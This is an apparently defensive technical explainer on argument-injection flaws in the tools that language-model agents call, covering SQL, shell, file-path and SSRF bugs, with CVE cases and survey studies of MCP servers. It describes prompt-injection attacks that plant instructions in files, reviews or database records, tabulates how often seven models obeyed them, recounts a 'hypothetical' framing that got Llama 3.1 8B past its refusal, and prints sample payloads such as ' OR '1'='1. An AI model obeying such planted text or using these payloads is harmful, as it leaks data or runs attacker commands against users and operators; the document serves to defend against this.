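Some text arguments can change what a tool does, whereas a mistyped payee number only makes a working tool send money to the wrong place. The change happens when a program joins the argument to a longer string and passes the result to a second program that interprets it, such as a database. The string doesn't mark which part the developer wrote and which part came from outside, so if the argument contains characters with a special meaning, the second program may treat part of it as instructions.

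Suppose the bank's `list_payees` tool builds its query in SQL, the usual language for databases, like this:

```python
query = (f"SELECT payee_id, name FROM payees "
         f"WHERE customer_id = {customer_id} AND name = '{search_text}'")
```

The search text "Northern Electric" works as intended. The search text "O'Brien" doesn't, because SQL uses single quotation marks to enclose text. The apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database tries to interpret the rest as SQL and reports an error. An attacker can instead choose text that produces valid SQL. With the textbook example `' OR '1'='1`, the condition for customer 7 becomes

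```sql
WHERE customer_id = 7 AND name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, and '1' always equals '1', so the condition is true for every row and the tool returns the saved payees of all the bank's customers. A schema that requires a string accepts all three search texts.

### What changes when a model writes the argument

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examine how eight classic types of web flaw could occur in an application that uses a language model. They conclude that the model usually passes an attacker's influence on to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself.

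However, the model does make such components easier to reach. One of their examples is an MCP server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud and had a command injection flaw, listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-5277. Such servers often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't send them anything. But an outsider can hide an instruction in a file that the developer's coding assistant later reads. When the developer asks the assistant to list some cloud storage, the model may add an extra command to the argument, and the server runs it.

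Filters on incoming messages are also less useful, because the dangerous text may not exist until the model writes it. In a 2024 attack on DeepSeek's chat website, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe, the attacker's message contained an encoded script. The model decoded the script, and the website ran it in the user's browser.

Developers may also trust these arguments too much because, unlike input from a web form, a tool call comes from the company's own orchestrator and looks like one internal function calling another. For example, some tools in the agent framework Agno passed arguments from the model straight to functions that run code and system commands. According to *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, an attacker could exploit this by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent processes.

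A developer usually can't tell which of the texts a model has read shaped a particular argument, so it is safest to trust the argument no more than the least trustworthy of those texts. If the bank assistant has read an uploaded letter, the text of its next search may have come from whoever wrote the letter.

### SQL queries

The repair for `list_payees` is to keep the query and the values apart:

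```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT payee_id, name FROM payees WHERE customer_id = ? AND name = ?",
    (customer_id, search_text),
)
```

The question marks are bound parameters. They mark where values go, and the database treats anything supplied there as data. A search for "O'Brien" now finds that payee, and the attacker's text matches only a payee whose name is exactly `' OR '1'='1`.

Bound parameters work for values but not for the names of tables or columns. If the model can choose to sort payees by name or date, the tool should look up the model's choice in a list of permitted columns and refuse anything else.

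The tool's database account should also have as few rights as possible. `list_payees` only needs to read one table, so its account shouldn't be able to delete payees or read transactions. This limits the damage if a developer forgets a bound parameter.

Neither measure restricts whose data the query may return. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor gave it and revealed other customers' email addresses and shipping details. Bound parameters would not have prevented this, because nothing was injected into the query. The query above does prevent it by including `customer_id`, as long as the application takes that value from the customer's login and not from the model.

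### When the model writes the whole query

A bank may want its assistant to answer questions that its developers didn't foresee, such as how much a customer spent on trains last year. It could give the model a tool called `run_query` whose only parameter is a complete SQL query. Bound parameters can't protect this tool, because they keep outside values from changing a query the developer wrote, and here the model writes the whole query.

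Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, and other researchers have since described other kinds of flaw that arise in the same way. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's summary, the study's chatbot used LangChain, a software library for connecting models to other programs. LangChain prompted the model for a query and ran it on a database, using an account that could read and change every table. A visitor who knew no SQL could ask in plain English for the contents of the users table, and the model would translate the request into `SELECT * FROM users`.

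Pedro and colleagues also showed an indirect attack, in which the attacker stored a database record containing an instruction to answer that there were no job postings. When another user later asked about jobs, the chatbot could read the record and give that answer. Instructions that forbade the model to write dangerous queries were not a reliable defence, because prompt injection could override them.

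Newer models are harder to manipulate in this way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, though they didn't try to improve the prompts. A developer still shouldn't rely on the model to refuse, because an attacker may find a better prompt, or the model may write a harmful query by mistake.

The controls therefore have to apply to the finished query. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and a check of the query's syntax tree. The syntax tree, which a parser produces from the query, shows the type of statement and which tables it uses, including any in nested queries. Checking it is therefore more reliable than searching the text for words such as `DELETE`, which could also appear in a customer's payment reference.

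These controls still allow a query for every customer's transactions, because the table is permitted and the query only reads. The bank can prevent this with row-level security, a database feature that limits each query to certain rows, in this case those of the logged-in customer. The table shows what each control does with four queries:

| Query from the model | Read-only account | List of permitted tables | Row-level security |
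|---|---|---|---|
| Total the customer's train fares | allows | allows | uses only the customer's rows |
| Delete all payees | **refuses** | allows | deletes only the customer's payees |
| Read the staff table | allows | **refuses** | no effect without a rule for that table |
| Read all transactions | allows | allows | **returns only the customer's rows** |

The application has to pass the logged-in customer's identity to the database, and the model's query must not be able to change it. Limits on running time and the number of rows also help, because a badly written query can slow down the database for everyone.

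None of this stops the attack with the false record about job postings. The query is legitimate and its result contains the planted text, so the defence has to check what the model does next.

If most questions fall into a few types, the bank can avoid model-written queries altogether. A tool that takes a category, a start date and an end date can use a fixed query with bound parameters to answer the question about trains.

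### Shell commands

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and developers often use one to start other programs from their code. Suppose `export_report` compresses its file with a program called gzip:

```python
subprocess.run("gzip " + file_name, shell=True)
```

In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and starts another. If the model passes `march.csv; echo hello` as the name of a file to compress, the shell compresses `march.csv` and then runs `echo hello`. Any other command could replace `echo hello`. Harmless file names can also cause errors. The shell uses spaces to separate arguments, so it treats `march report.csv` as two files.

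The repair is to pass a list of arguments and not use a shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["gzip", "--", file_name])
```

The operating system now starts gzip and gives it the file name as a single argument. Semicolons and spaces have no special meaning because no shell interprets them. However, gzip would normally treat a file name that begins with a hyphen as an option. The `--` prevents this by marking the end of the options. For programs that don't support this marker, the tool has to refuse values that begin with a hyphen. The best solution is often a library function that compresses the file without starting another program.

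Putting quotation marks around the argument is a weaker fix, because the argument may contain a quotation mark. GitLab's *GHSA-vcv2-r9jh-99m5* (2026) describes this flaw in agentic-flow, whose MCP tools put parameters such as a task or a name into shell commands. A malicious value could break out of the quotation marks and run other commands. The developers had already fixed the same type of flaw elsewhere in the project but had missed these tools.

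Markdownify, an MCP server that converts files and web pages to Markdown text, had a similar flaw. According to releasealert.dev's *zcaceres/markdownify-mcp*, versions before 0.0.2 put unchecked input into the commands they ran.

### File paths

A path needs no second command to cause harm. Suppose `export_report` saves its file like this:

```python
open("/srv/reports/" + file_name, "w")
```

With the file name `../../public/march.csv`, the full path is `/srv/reports/../../public/march.csv`, which leads to `/public`. Checking that the path begins with `/srv/reports/` wouldn't help, because it does. The program has to work out where the path leads before it tests whether that place is inside the permitted folder:

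```python
base = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()
target = (base / file_name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise ValueError("The file must be in the reports folder")
```

`resolve()` removes every `..` and follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another place. The last test compares whole folder names because a plain text comparison could accept `/srv/reports-old`, which begins with the same characters as `/srv/reports`.

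Someone who can create links in the reports folder might get around this check by changing a link after the check runs but before the program opens the file, so other users shouldn't be able to write there. The check also lets one customer's report overwrite another's if both have the same name. The application can prevent this by saving each customer's reports in a separate folder, which it chooses based on the login. The bank could also remove the `file_name` parameter and generate the name itself.

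Reading files can be as harmful as writing them. Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, reports in *mcp-markdownify-server@0.0.1 vulnerabilities* that an attacker's prompt could make Markdownify's file tool read arbitrary files on the computer running the server.

### Web requests

Now suppose the bank adds a tool that downloads a bill from a web address:

```python
page = requests.get(url)
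```

The model supplies the address, but the bank's server sends the request. That server can reach systems that outsiders can't, such as other machines on the bank's private network. The address `127.0.0.1` always means the machine itself, where developers often run administrative services without a password because other machines can't connect to them. Making a server send such requests for an attacker is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

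It is hard to judge a web address by its text. Before connecting, a computer looks up the numerical address, or IP address, that belongs to the host name, and anyone who owns a domain can make its name point to a private IP address. The site can also answer with a redirect, which tells the program to fetch another address. A safe tool has to check where each request goes:

```
repeat at most 5 times:
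    refuse the URL unless it begins with https
    look up the IP address of the host name
    refuse the URL unless the IP address is public
    connect to exactly that IP address, without following redirects
    if the answer is not a redirect, return it
    otherwise, take the new URL from the redirect
refuse the request
```

*Safe Fetch MCP Server*, a project that offers a protected download tool, describes much the same steps. Connecting to the IP address that passed the check matters because, if the download library looks up the name again, it might get a different address and connect to a private machine.

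This procedure protects the private network, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending data out. An attacker can have the model add a customer's balance to the URL of a public website the attacker owns, and the request delivers the data. Only a list of permitted destinations prevents this.

The bank could also leave the address out of the tool's parameters. The model would supply the payee number P-17, and the application would look up the electricity company's billing address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this design and also suggest network rules that block the server from connecting to anything it doesn't need. Those rules still work if the code contains a mistake.

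### How seven models handled an unprotected download tool

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how much the model itself can protect such a tool. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an assistant whose only tool fetched any web address. An administrative service on the same machine could list users' personal data and delete users, and it accepted requests only from that machine.

In four of the tests, an attacker typed a request into the chat that included the internal address. The attacker wanted the agent to find out whether a service was running, read user records, delete data, or send a request that changed data but returned an empty answer. In a fifth test, the attacker planted the request in a concert review, and an ordinary user then asked about the concert. The researchers repeated the fifth test with stricter instructions that listed the permitted addresses and told the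 model to refuse all others. Each figure is the number of successful attacks out of ten:

| Model | Find service | Read records | Delete data | Empty answer | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
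| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same unsafe tool was therefore easy to exploit with some models, while every attempt failed with two others. The stricter instructions stopped all the attacks that came through the chat. They also stopped the planted review with GPT-oss, but with Llama that attack succeeded more often. The review included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, which Llama apparently treated as true.

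The increase from six to ten may partly be chance. The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so earlier answers could affect later ones. The attacks were also simple and not tailored to the models that refused. Ten refusals in this test don't show that GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 would withstand a determined attacker.

The list of permitted addresses was only in the model's instructions, and the tool would fetch any address it received. If the tool had enforced the list, the review's claim would have had no effect on any of the seven models.

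### Why Markdownify's repair was incomplete

Even a check in the tool's own code can test the wrong thing. In May 2025, Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* disclosed CVE-2025-5276, a flaw in three Markdownify tools that fetch web content. In Snyk's demonstration, the agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions to read a file on the user's computer with another Markdownify tool and send the contents to the attacker in a web address.

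*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw through the code of the tool `webpage-to-markdown`. The tool has one required parameter, a string called `url`. The original code checked only that the string wasn't empty before fetching the page.

The patch added two tests, shown here in shortened form:

```js
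const parsedUrl = new URL(url);
if (!["http:", "https:"].includes(parsedUrl.protocol)) refuse();
if (is_ip_private(parsedUrl.hostname)) refuse();
```

The first check refuses URLs that don't use web protocols, such as those beginning with `file:`. The second refuses private IP addresses. A user soon commented that these checks were minimal and had inherited the weaknesses of an earlier project.

The *markdownify mcp Report* explains what went wrong. The function `is_ip_private` examined the host name as text and never looked up its IP address. The download function also followed redirects automatically, without checking the new address. The patched server therefore handled four kinds of address as follows:

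| Address in the call | Patched check | Where the request ends up |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary public page | allows | the public page |
| `http://127.0.0.1` | refuses | nowhere |
| `http://localhost` | **allows** | the server's own machine |
| A public page that redirects to a private address | **allows** | the private address |

The name `localhost` normally refers to the same machine as `127.0.0.1`, but it isn't an IP address, so the test for private IP addresses didn't recognise it.

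The bypass received its own number, CVE-2025-65512, in December 2025. Either CVE record can mislead a developer who reads it alone. The GCVE (2025) entry for the original flaw lists versions before 1.0.0 as affected, which suggests that upgrading solves the problem. The GCVE (2025) entry for the bypass lists version 0.0.2 and earlier, but Snyk's December 2025 advisory covers every version and says there is no fixed version.

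In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) reported the same mistake in the web search server mcp-searxng, which compared host names with a blocklist without looking up their IP addresses.

### Why command filters fail

Some agents need to run commands that developers can't list in advance. A coding assistant may have a tool that takes a whole shell command, just as `run_query` takes a whole SQL query. Developers often protect such a tool with a blocklist of forbidden words or patterns, and pass a command to the shell only if it contains none of them.

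A filter that uses a blocklist has to interpret the text exactly as the shell does. A shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and expands abbreviations before it runs anything, so the command it runs may look quite different from the text the filter approved. To be safe, a blocklist would have to cover every way of writing every dangerous command.

The agent framework MS-Agent used a blocklist of this kind. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, calls such filtering "inherently fragile" in its notice *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), and recommends strict allowlists and stronger isolation. The developers had given the centre neither a patch nor a statement when it published the notice. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a 2026 survey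 by the security company Adversa AI found a flaw, GuardFall, that lets attackers bypass the command filters of 10 of 11 popular open-source agents.

As with tools, an allowlist is safer than a blocklist because it blocks anything its author forgot to list. But it fails in the same way if the shell interprets the text differently from the check. GitLab's *GHSA-5jv7-2mjm-h6qj* (2026) describes a supposedly read-only shell function in PraisonAI, another agent framework. The function checked only the first word of a command against a list of safe programs, while the shell ran the whole command, including anything chained after the first program.

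Network-AI, an orchestrator, compared the whole text of a command with patterns such as `git *`. The asterisk matches any text, including a second command. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54051*, version 5.9.1 splits the command into a list of arguments, rejects special shell characters outside quotation marks, and runs the program without a shell.

An attacker can inject a command if a filter misses a single character that the shell treats as special. The filter on the shell tool in ag2, an open-source framework for building agents, didn't block line breaks, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), a page that reproduces the official CVE record. A shell treats a line break as the end of a command, so an attacker could add another command on a new line. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 up to, but not including, 1.1.1, which fixes it. Its severity score is 8.8 out of 10, and there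 were no known attacks when the record appeared on November 5, 2026.

The AG2 framework's current documentation, *Sandbox Shell Tool*, describes a design that avoids the mismatch. In restricted mode, AG2 splits the command into words once, checks that list, and then runs the same list without a shell, so nothing can change between the check and the execution. As a result, the agent can't pass one program's output to another or use an asterisk to select files.

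ag2 passes the model's command to a shell unchecked unless the developer sets at least one restriction, which turns on restricted mode. By contrast, Pydantic's shell tool, which supports both allowlists and blocklists, blocks a list of destructive programs by default.

### What an allowlist should contain

For identifiers and other values with a fixed form, the simplest allowlist is a pattern. If report names may contain only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, followed by `.csv`, no name can contain a semicolon or refer to a parent folder. Patterns work badly for ordinary text. A rule that forbids apostrophes in names would stop the attack on `list_payees`, but it would also stop customers from finding O'Brien. Bound parameters and argument lists are better for text because they accept any character without giving it a special meaning.

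A list of permitted commands is only as safe as the programs on it. AG2 leaves `find`, `file` and `git` out of its built-in read-only list because their arguments can make them write files or run other programs. One of AG2's example allowlists includes `python`, which lets an agent write and run a script that can do anything the agent's account can do. AG2 also warns that blocklists can't stop a permitted program from starting a forbidden one.

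A coding assistant can hardly work without running code, so a developer can't solve this by shortening the list. The agent's commands should instead run in an isolated environment, such as a container, with only the files they need and no network access unless the task requires it. AG2 recommends this for untrusted prompts. A harmful script could still damage the files inside the container, but it couldn't read the developer's passwords or reach the company's other machines.

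## How common are unchecked arguments in published tools?

Estimates of the share of MCP servers with security flaws range from about 40% to 97%, and the higher figures mostly count unconfirmed warnings. The best evidence on confirmed flaws comes from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026), which ran the tools of 273 public servers with hostile arguments and confirmed flaws in 118 of the servers (43%), though many of these flaws do little harm.

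### How ToFu turns a description into a test

ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software with many generated inputs to find faults. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool with an unchecked argument usually doesn't crash. For example, `export_report` returns normally even if it saves a customer's transactions in a public folder.

The schema is little help in choosing inputs, because it may describe a file path and a web address both as strings. But the tool's description usually explains what each value is for, since a model needs to know that to use the tool. ToFu uses the same text to plan its tests:

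1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the tool's name, description and schema. It picks suitable checks from a library of 74, about three per tool on average. Some other checks run on every tool.
2. For each check on inputs, the model writes down how the tool should respond to a hostile value. The tool may have to return an error, or it may return something harmless such as an empty list. If the tool exists to process such values, it may accept them.
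3. The model adapts known attack strings to the tool's schema, which gives about 11 sets of arguments per tool.
4. The fuzzer runs the tool for 60 seconds, varying these arguments and keeping the variants that reach new parts of the code.

Ordinary code determines whether a tool has failed, because the model has no role after the third step. In Python servers, ToFu records every file the tool opens, every program it starts and every connection it makes. It then checks each file's real location against the permitted folder, as the repaired `export_report` does.

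ToFu can't look inside JavaScript servers in this way. There it compares the input with the tool's response:

```
violation  =  Hostile(x) and not Rejected(x)
```

`Hostile(x)` is true if a check classifies the input x as dangerous, and `Rejected(x)` is true if the tool refused x or returned one of the harmless values from the second step.

One of the tested tools takes screenshots of web pages. Its only required parameter is described as "The URL of the webpage to screenshot". ToFu passed it `file:///etc/passwd`, the address of a local file that lists the server's user accounts. The tool should have rejected the address because it isn't a web page, but it returned an image and reported success. When the researchers repeated the call by hand, they found the tool would show any file the server's account could read.

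In this case, only the word "webpage" suggested a limit. Many tool descriptions are no more specific. Shi and colleagues, who traced the Markdownify flaw through its code, also examined the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. Only 7% mentioned any security restriction, and 65% stated just the tool's basic function. Parameter descriptions were more useful, since 77% included some constraint on the input.

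The results depend heavily on having the model choose which checks to run. Without that step, the number of suspected path traversal bugs fell from about 100 to zero. Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. It also found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed.

### From 13,875 records to 273 working servers

Ananto and colleagues started from a public catalogue of MCP projects and lost most of them along the way:

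| Stage | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Records in the catalogue | 13,875 |
| At least ten GitHub stars, not archived, not a client, no duplicates | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one recognisable tool in the code | 1,404 |
| Installs and lists its tools | 482 |
| Runs at least one tool call | 417 |
| At least one call succeeds | 273 |

The last steps favour simple tools that work without an account, such as file converters and note stores. The bank's `transfer` tool would have dropped out because it needs a login to the bank's systems. Even some of the 273 servers barely worked. One had 123 tools, but all except one failed at login.

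The 273 servers have 3,405 tools, of which 343 (10%) had a confirmed bug. The share among tools that ran must be higher, because only about 1,500 could run when the experiment was repeated later.

The 43% figure also doesn't cover private tools. ToFu tested public code, as did the other large studies of MCP servers. A company's internal tools could be safer because someone reviews them before use, or less safe because no outside researchers look for their flaws.

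### What the 253 bugs do

ToFu first reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reproduced them and read the code, rejecting 103 as harmless and merging 152 duplicates. That left 253:

| Class | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns markup from an argument unchanged, and a browser that displays it may run a script |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder |
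| Log injection | 58 | An argument with line breaks adds false entries to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool connects to a private address |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out in the same call |
| Command injection | 3 | Part of an argument runs as a command |
| Leftover file | 1 | The tool leaves a temporary file behind |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the bugs, and their harm depends on where the text ends up. A script in a tool's output does nothing if no browser displays it, and a false log entry matters little if the log is only for debugging. The other 80 bugs affect at most 80 servers, or 29% of those tested. The true share is probably well below that, because one server for searching research papers had 19 bugs of several classes.

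Some flaws had real effects on the test machine. One server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions that it hadn't opened, and a third started new processes without limit.

ToFu passes its arguments straight to the tool, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could get a model to write them. Ananto and colleagues argue that tools should assume an attacker can, and they demonstrate such an attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They gave the model a dummy tool called `launch_missiles` and asked it to repeat the text of a call to that tool. The model refused at first. When they described the request as hypothetical, it produced the call, and the orchestrator immediately ran it with the attacker's number as the argument. They reproduced the behaviour with six orchestrators.

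The tests with the concert website suggested that newer models may be harder to trick. None of these experiments shows how often criminals exploit such flaws in practice. ToFu also doesn't cover honest mistakes, so a payment tool could pass all of ToFu's checks and still accept payee P-71 when the customer meant P-17.

### What people have reported

Public vulnerability reports contain a very different mix of flaws. In their July 2026 study, Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database and the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers for reports up to February 2026. They found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of the vulnerabilities, 27 (51%) were command injection and nine were path traversal. Forty (75%) take effect when an agent calls a tool, and the other 13 take effect earlier, when the server registers its tools.

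Repairs were often slow. Fixes came an average of 37.3 days after the first public report, and flaws still open when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The average fix changed 204 lines of code in three or four files, though a few very large fixes could account for much of that average.

Of the 41 vulnerabilities with a repair to examine, four (9.8%) were still exploitable afterwards. Four cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that Markdownify's incomplete repair was not an isolated case. A developer who installs a patched version should still test it with a few hostile values.

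*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, November 2026) presents a smaller dataset. The researchers started with 119 records from the CVE catalogue, dated January 2025 to February 2026, and kept 24. Many of the others were unrelated to AI, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging and Linux drivers. The 24 include seven cases of command injection, five of path traversal and four of remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. The researchers attribute 18 of the 24 (75%) to weak input validation.

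Three of the most severe entries concern Anthropic's MCP server for git, a program that tracks changes to code. In one, the server passed arguments to git without checking them, so a value that began with `--output` could act as an option. The `--` marker prevents the same problem when a tool calls gzip.

The two datasets overlap, so they don't confirm each other independently. They also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Both teams searched for the same keyword over nearly the same period, but Shi and colleagues counted 35 database entries about MCP servers, while He and colleagues counted 11. He and colleagues' other 13 entries concern client programs and software libraries.

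### Servers on the open internet

A vulnerability report describes a version of the code, not the servers people run. In July 2026, Padilla searched for MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet, confirmed 640, and tested 414 of them (*Exposed by Design*, 2026).

Padilla's software sent hostile values to each server's tools and watched for changes in the size or timing of the responses. For example, a document search tool returned a much longer response to the search text `' OR 1=1 --` than to an ordinary query, because the text had changed the SQL query. Another server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request to fetch an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that leads nowhere, which suggested that the server could reach the internal address.

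Padilla verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand, but one server can have several, so this count can't be converted into a share of the 414 servers. The automatic tests flagged possible command or SQL injection on 38 servers (9%) and possible server-side request forgery on 29 (7%). Both counts include unconfirmed cases.

Missing logins were much more common. About 92% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, a standard system for granting access, although some used other kinds of keys. Judging by their names and descriptions, 687 tools across the 640 servers could run shell commands without any login. Checking arguments does little to protect such a tool, because an attacker can use it as its developer intended.

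These results describe a fast-changing group of servers at one point in time. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. The study also leaves out servers that run on a user's own computer, which may be the majority. One person verified all 68 vulnerabilities, so nobody has independently checked those judgements.

### Why command injection dominates the reports but not ToFu's results

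The difference is too large to be chance:

| Class | ToFu, 253 bugs | Shi and colleagues, 53 reports | He and colleagues, 24 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 3 (1%) | 27 (51%) | 7 (29%) |
| Path traversal | 64 (25%) | 9 (17%) | 5 (21%) |
| Reflected output or log injection | 173 (68%) | 0 | 1 (4%) |

Part of the explanation is which bugs people choose to report. Command injection can give an attacker control of the whole machine, so researchers look for it and maintainers publish warnings. He and colleagues found that 21 of their 24 vulnerabilities were rated high or critical in severity. Few people would report a false line in a debugging log. But even if we ignore reflected output and log injection, command injection accounts for only 3 of ToFu's remaining 80 bugs, so there must be other reasons.

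ToFu doesn't count tools that are meant to run commands. VIPER-MCP, another testing system, traces arguments through a server's code and then has an agent attempt the attack. Its agent used a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, to print the computer's list of user accounts, which VIPER-MCP recorded as a successful exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no alarm, because the tool's purpose is to run scripts. Excluding such tools makes sense when counting missing argument checks, but an attacker who can steer the agent can still misuse them, so a selection check would have to stop those calls.

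ToFu probably also misses some cases. Servers that need credentials or other software dropped out of the sample, and some of them may build shell commands. In JavaScript servers, ToFu's input check for command injection covers only parameters whose names suggest a command. If a tool pasted a parameter called `file_name` into a shell command, as in the earlier gzip example, this check wouldn't test it.

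Timing may also play a role. Maintainers had fixed many of the reported flaws before ToFu's tests, so a flaw could appear in the survey but not in the tested code.

Command injection is therefore probably more common than three cases per 273 servers. But it's unlikely to make up half of all unchecked arguments, as it does in the survey. A developer reviewing a typical file or note-taking tool should check the paths at least as carefully as the commands.

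### Why scanners disagree

The highest estimates come from scanners, most of which inspect code or descriptions without running the tool. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 popular Python servers and found at least one possible weakness in 191 (86%). The most common finding was missing authorization, which may not matter for a server that only its owner's computer can reach.

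In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (July 2026) tested the scanners themselves on 64,611 servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, so the ratings are of little use to a developer choosing between two servers. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often gave inconsistent results.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, measured how often each scanner's reports were correct. They ran five systems on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every reported flaw in an isolated environment:

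| System | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which matches code against fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the code without other help | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own system | 150 | 124 | 83% |

SCAN-MCP did best but was far from complete, missing 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. The researchers judged their own system's reports. They collected the servers between April and July 2025, so many may have changed since. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, but the 83% rate comes from just 100 servers and may not hold for the full set.

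Using one model to check another's findings removes many of them but doesn't establish which are real. In *Hunt Them All*, the security company Trend Micro used an AI agent to search about 19,000 servers for vulnerabilities. The agent flagged 17,558, and a second agent discarded obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted 438 (19%) for human review.

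Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with five other methods on their 273 servers. If a method's findings had nothing to do with ToFu's, the two would still flag some of the same servers by chance. ToFu flagged 118 servers and CodeQL 95, for example, so the expected overlap is 118 × 95 / 273, or about 41. The table compares this number with the actual overlap:

| Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Expected by chance |
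|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz, in which an agent tries to use each tool from its documentation | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, tracing stage only | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |
| CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing each tool once | 119 | 71 | 51 |

Most methods agreed with ToFu more often than chance would predict, but Cisco's scanner barely did. Most of the servers it flagged matched keyword rules, which detect what a tool can do, such as send email, rather than a missing check. Its results also depend on its settings. With three kinds of analysis it flagged 46 of these servers, but with only one of the three it produced two reports on the 100 servers that Zha and colleagues tested.

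Other disagreements arise because the methods detect different things. ToolFuzz, for instance, tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly from its documentation. Its findings include ordinary malfunctions as well as security problems.

ToFu did not flag 88 servers that at least one other method flagged. In about 63% of these, ToFu never reached the tool's main code because the server failed to start, stopped responding or rejected every input at a login or format check. Reading the code has a clear advantage in these cases.

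Running the tool is more useful when the code looks suspicious but nobody knows whether an attack would work. On a server for the content system Directus, VIPER-MCP traced a web address from an argument to a network request. Its agent then tested the tool with only an ordinary public address, which couldn't show whether the tool would accept a hostile one, so VIPER-MCP confirmed no flaw. ToFu tried hostile addresses, and the tool accepted them.

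A developer can combine the two approaches by scanning the code first and then calling the flagged tools with hostile values in an isolated environment. This may still miss flaws that involve several tools. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can have the agent write `rm` into a script with the first tool and run the script with the second. The second tool's filter doesn't block the script because it checks only the script's name.

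Of the 124 flaws that Zha and colleagues confirmed with SCAN-MCP, 19 needed such a chain of calls. When they ran only the last call of each chain, none of the 19 attacks worked. ToFu tests one call at a time, so the 253 bugs it found don't include flaws of this kind.

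## Should the model, a person, a gateway or the tool do the checking?

The tool, the model, the user and a gateway (the program between the orchestrator and the tools) could each stop a bad call, but they have different information. The tool's code determines what an argument does. The gateway can compare a call with the user's verified identity and the company's rules. The model can compare it with the conversation, and the user knows what they meant. None of them has all of this information, so a safe system has to divide the checks among them.

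### Why the tool must check its own arguments

Ananto and colleagues argue that developers have no basis for trusting the model or the orchestrator to send only sensible arguments. In the attack they demonstrated, the orchestrator ran a correctly formatted call even though the attacker had chosen every value. Nothing in a tool call authenticates who chose its arguments, so the code that acts on them has to enforce its own limits.

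The right check also depends on what that code does with a value, so Ananto and colleagues conclude that no universal check exists even for arguments of the same type. A check inside the tool also covers every caller, including scripts and other agents that bypass the orchestrator.

However, a tool receives only its arguments, so `transfer` can't detect a mistake like the $500 payment to the landlord.

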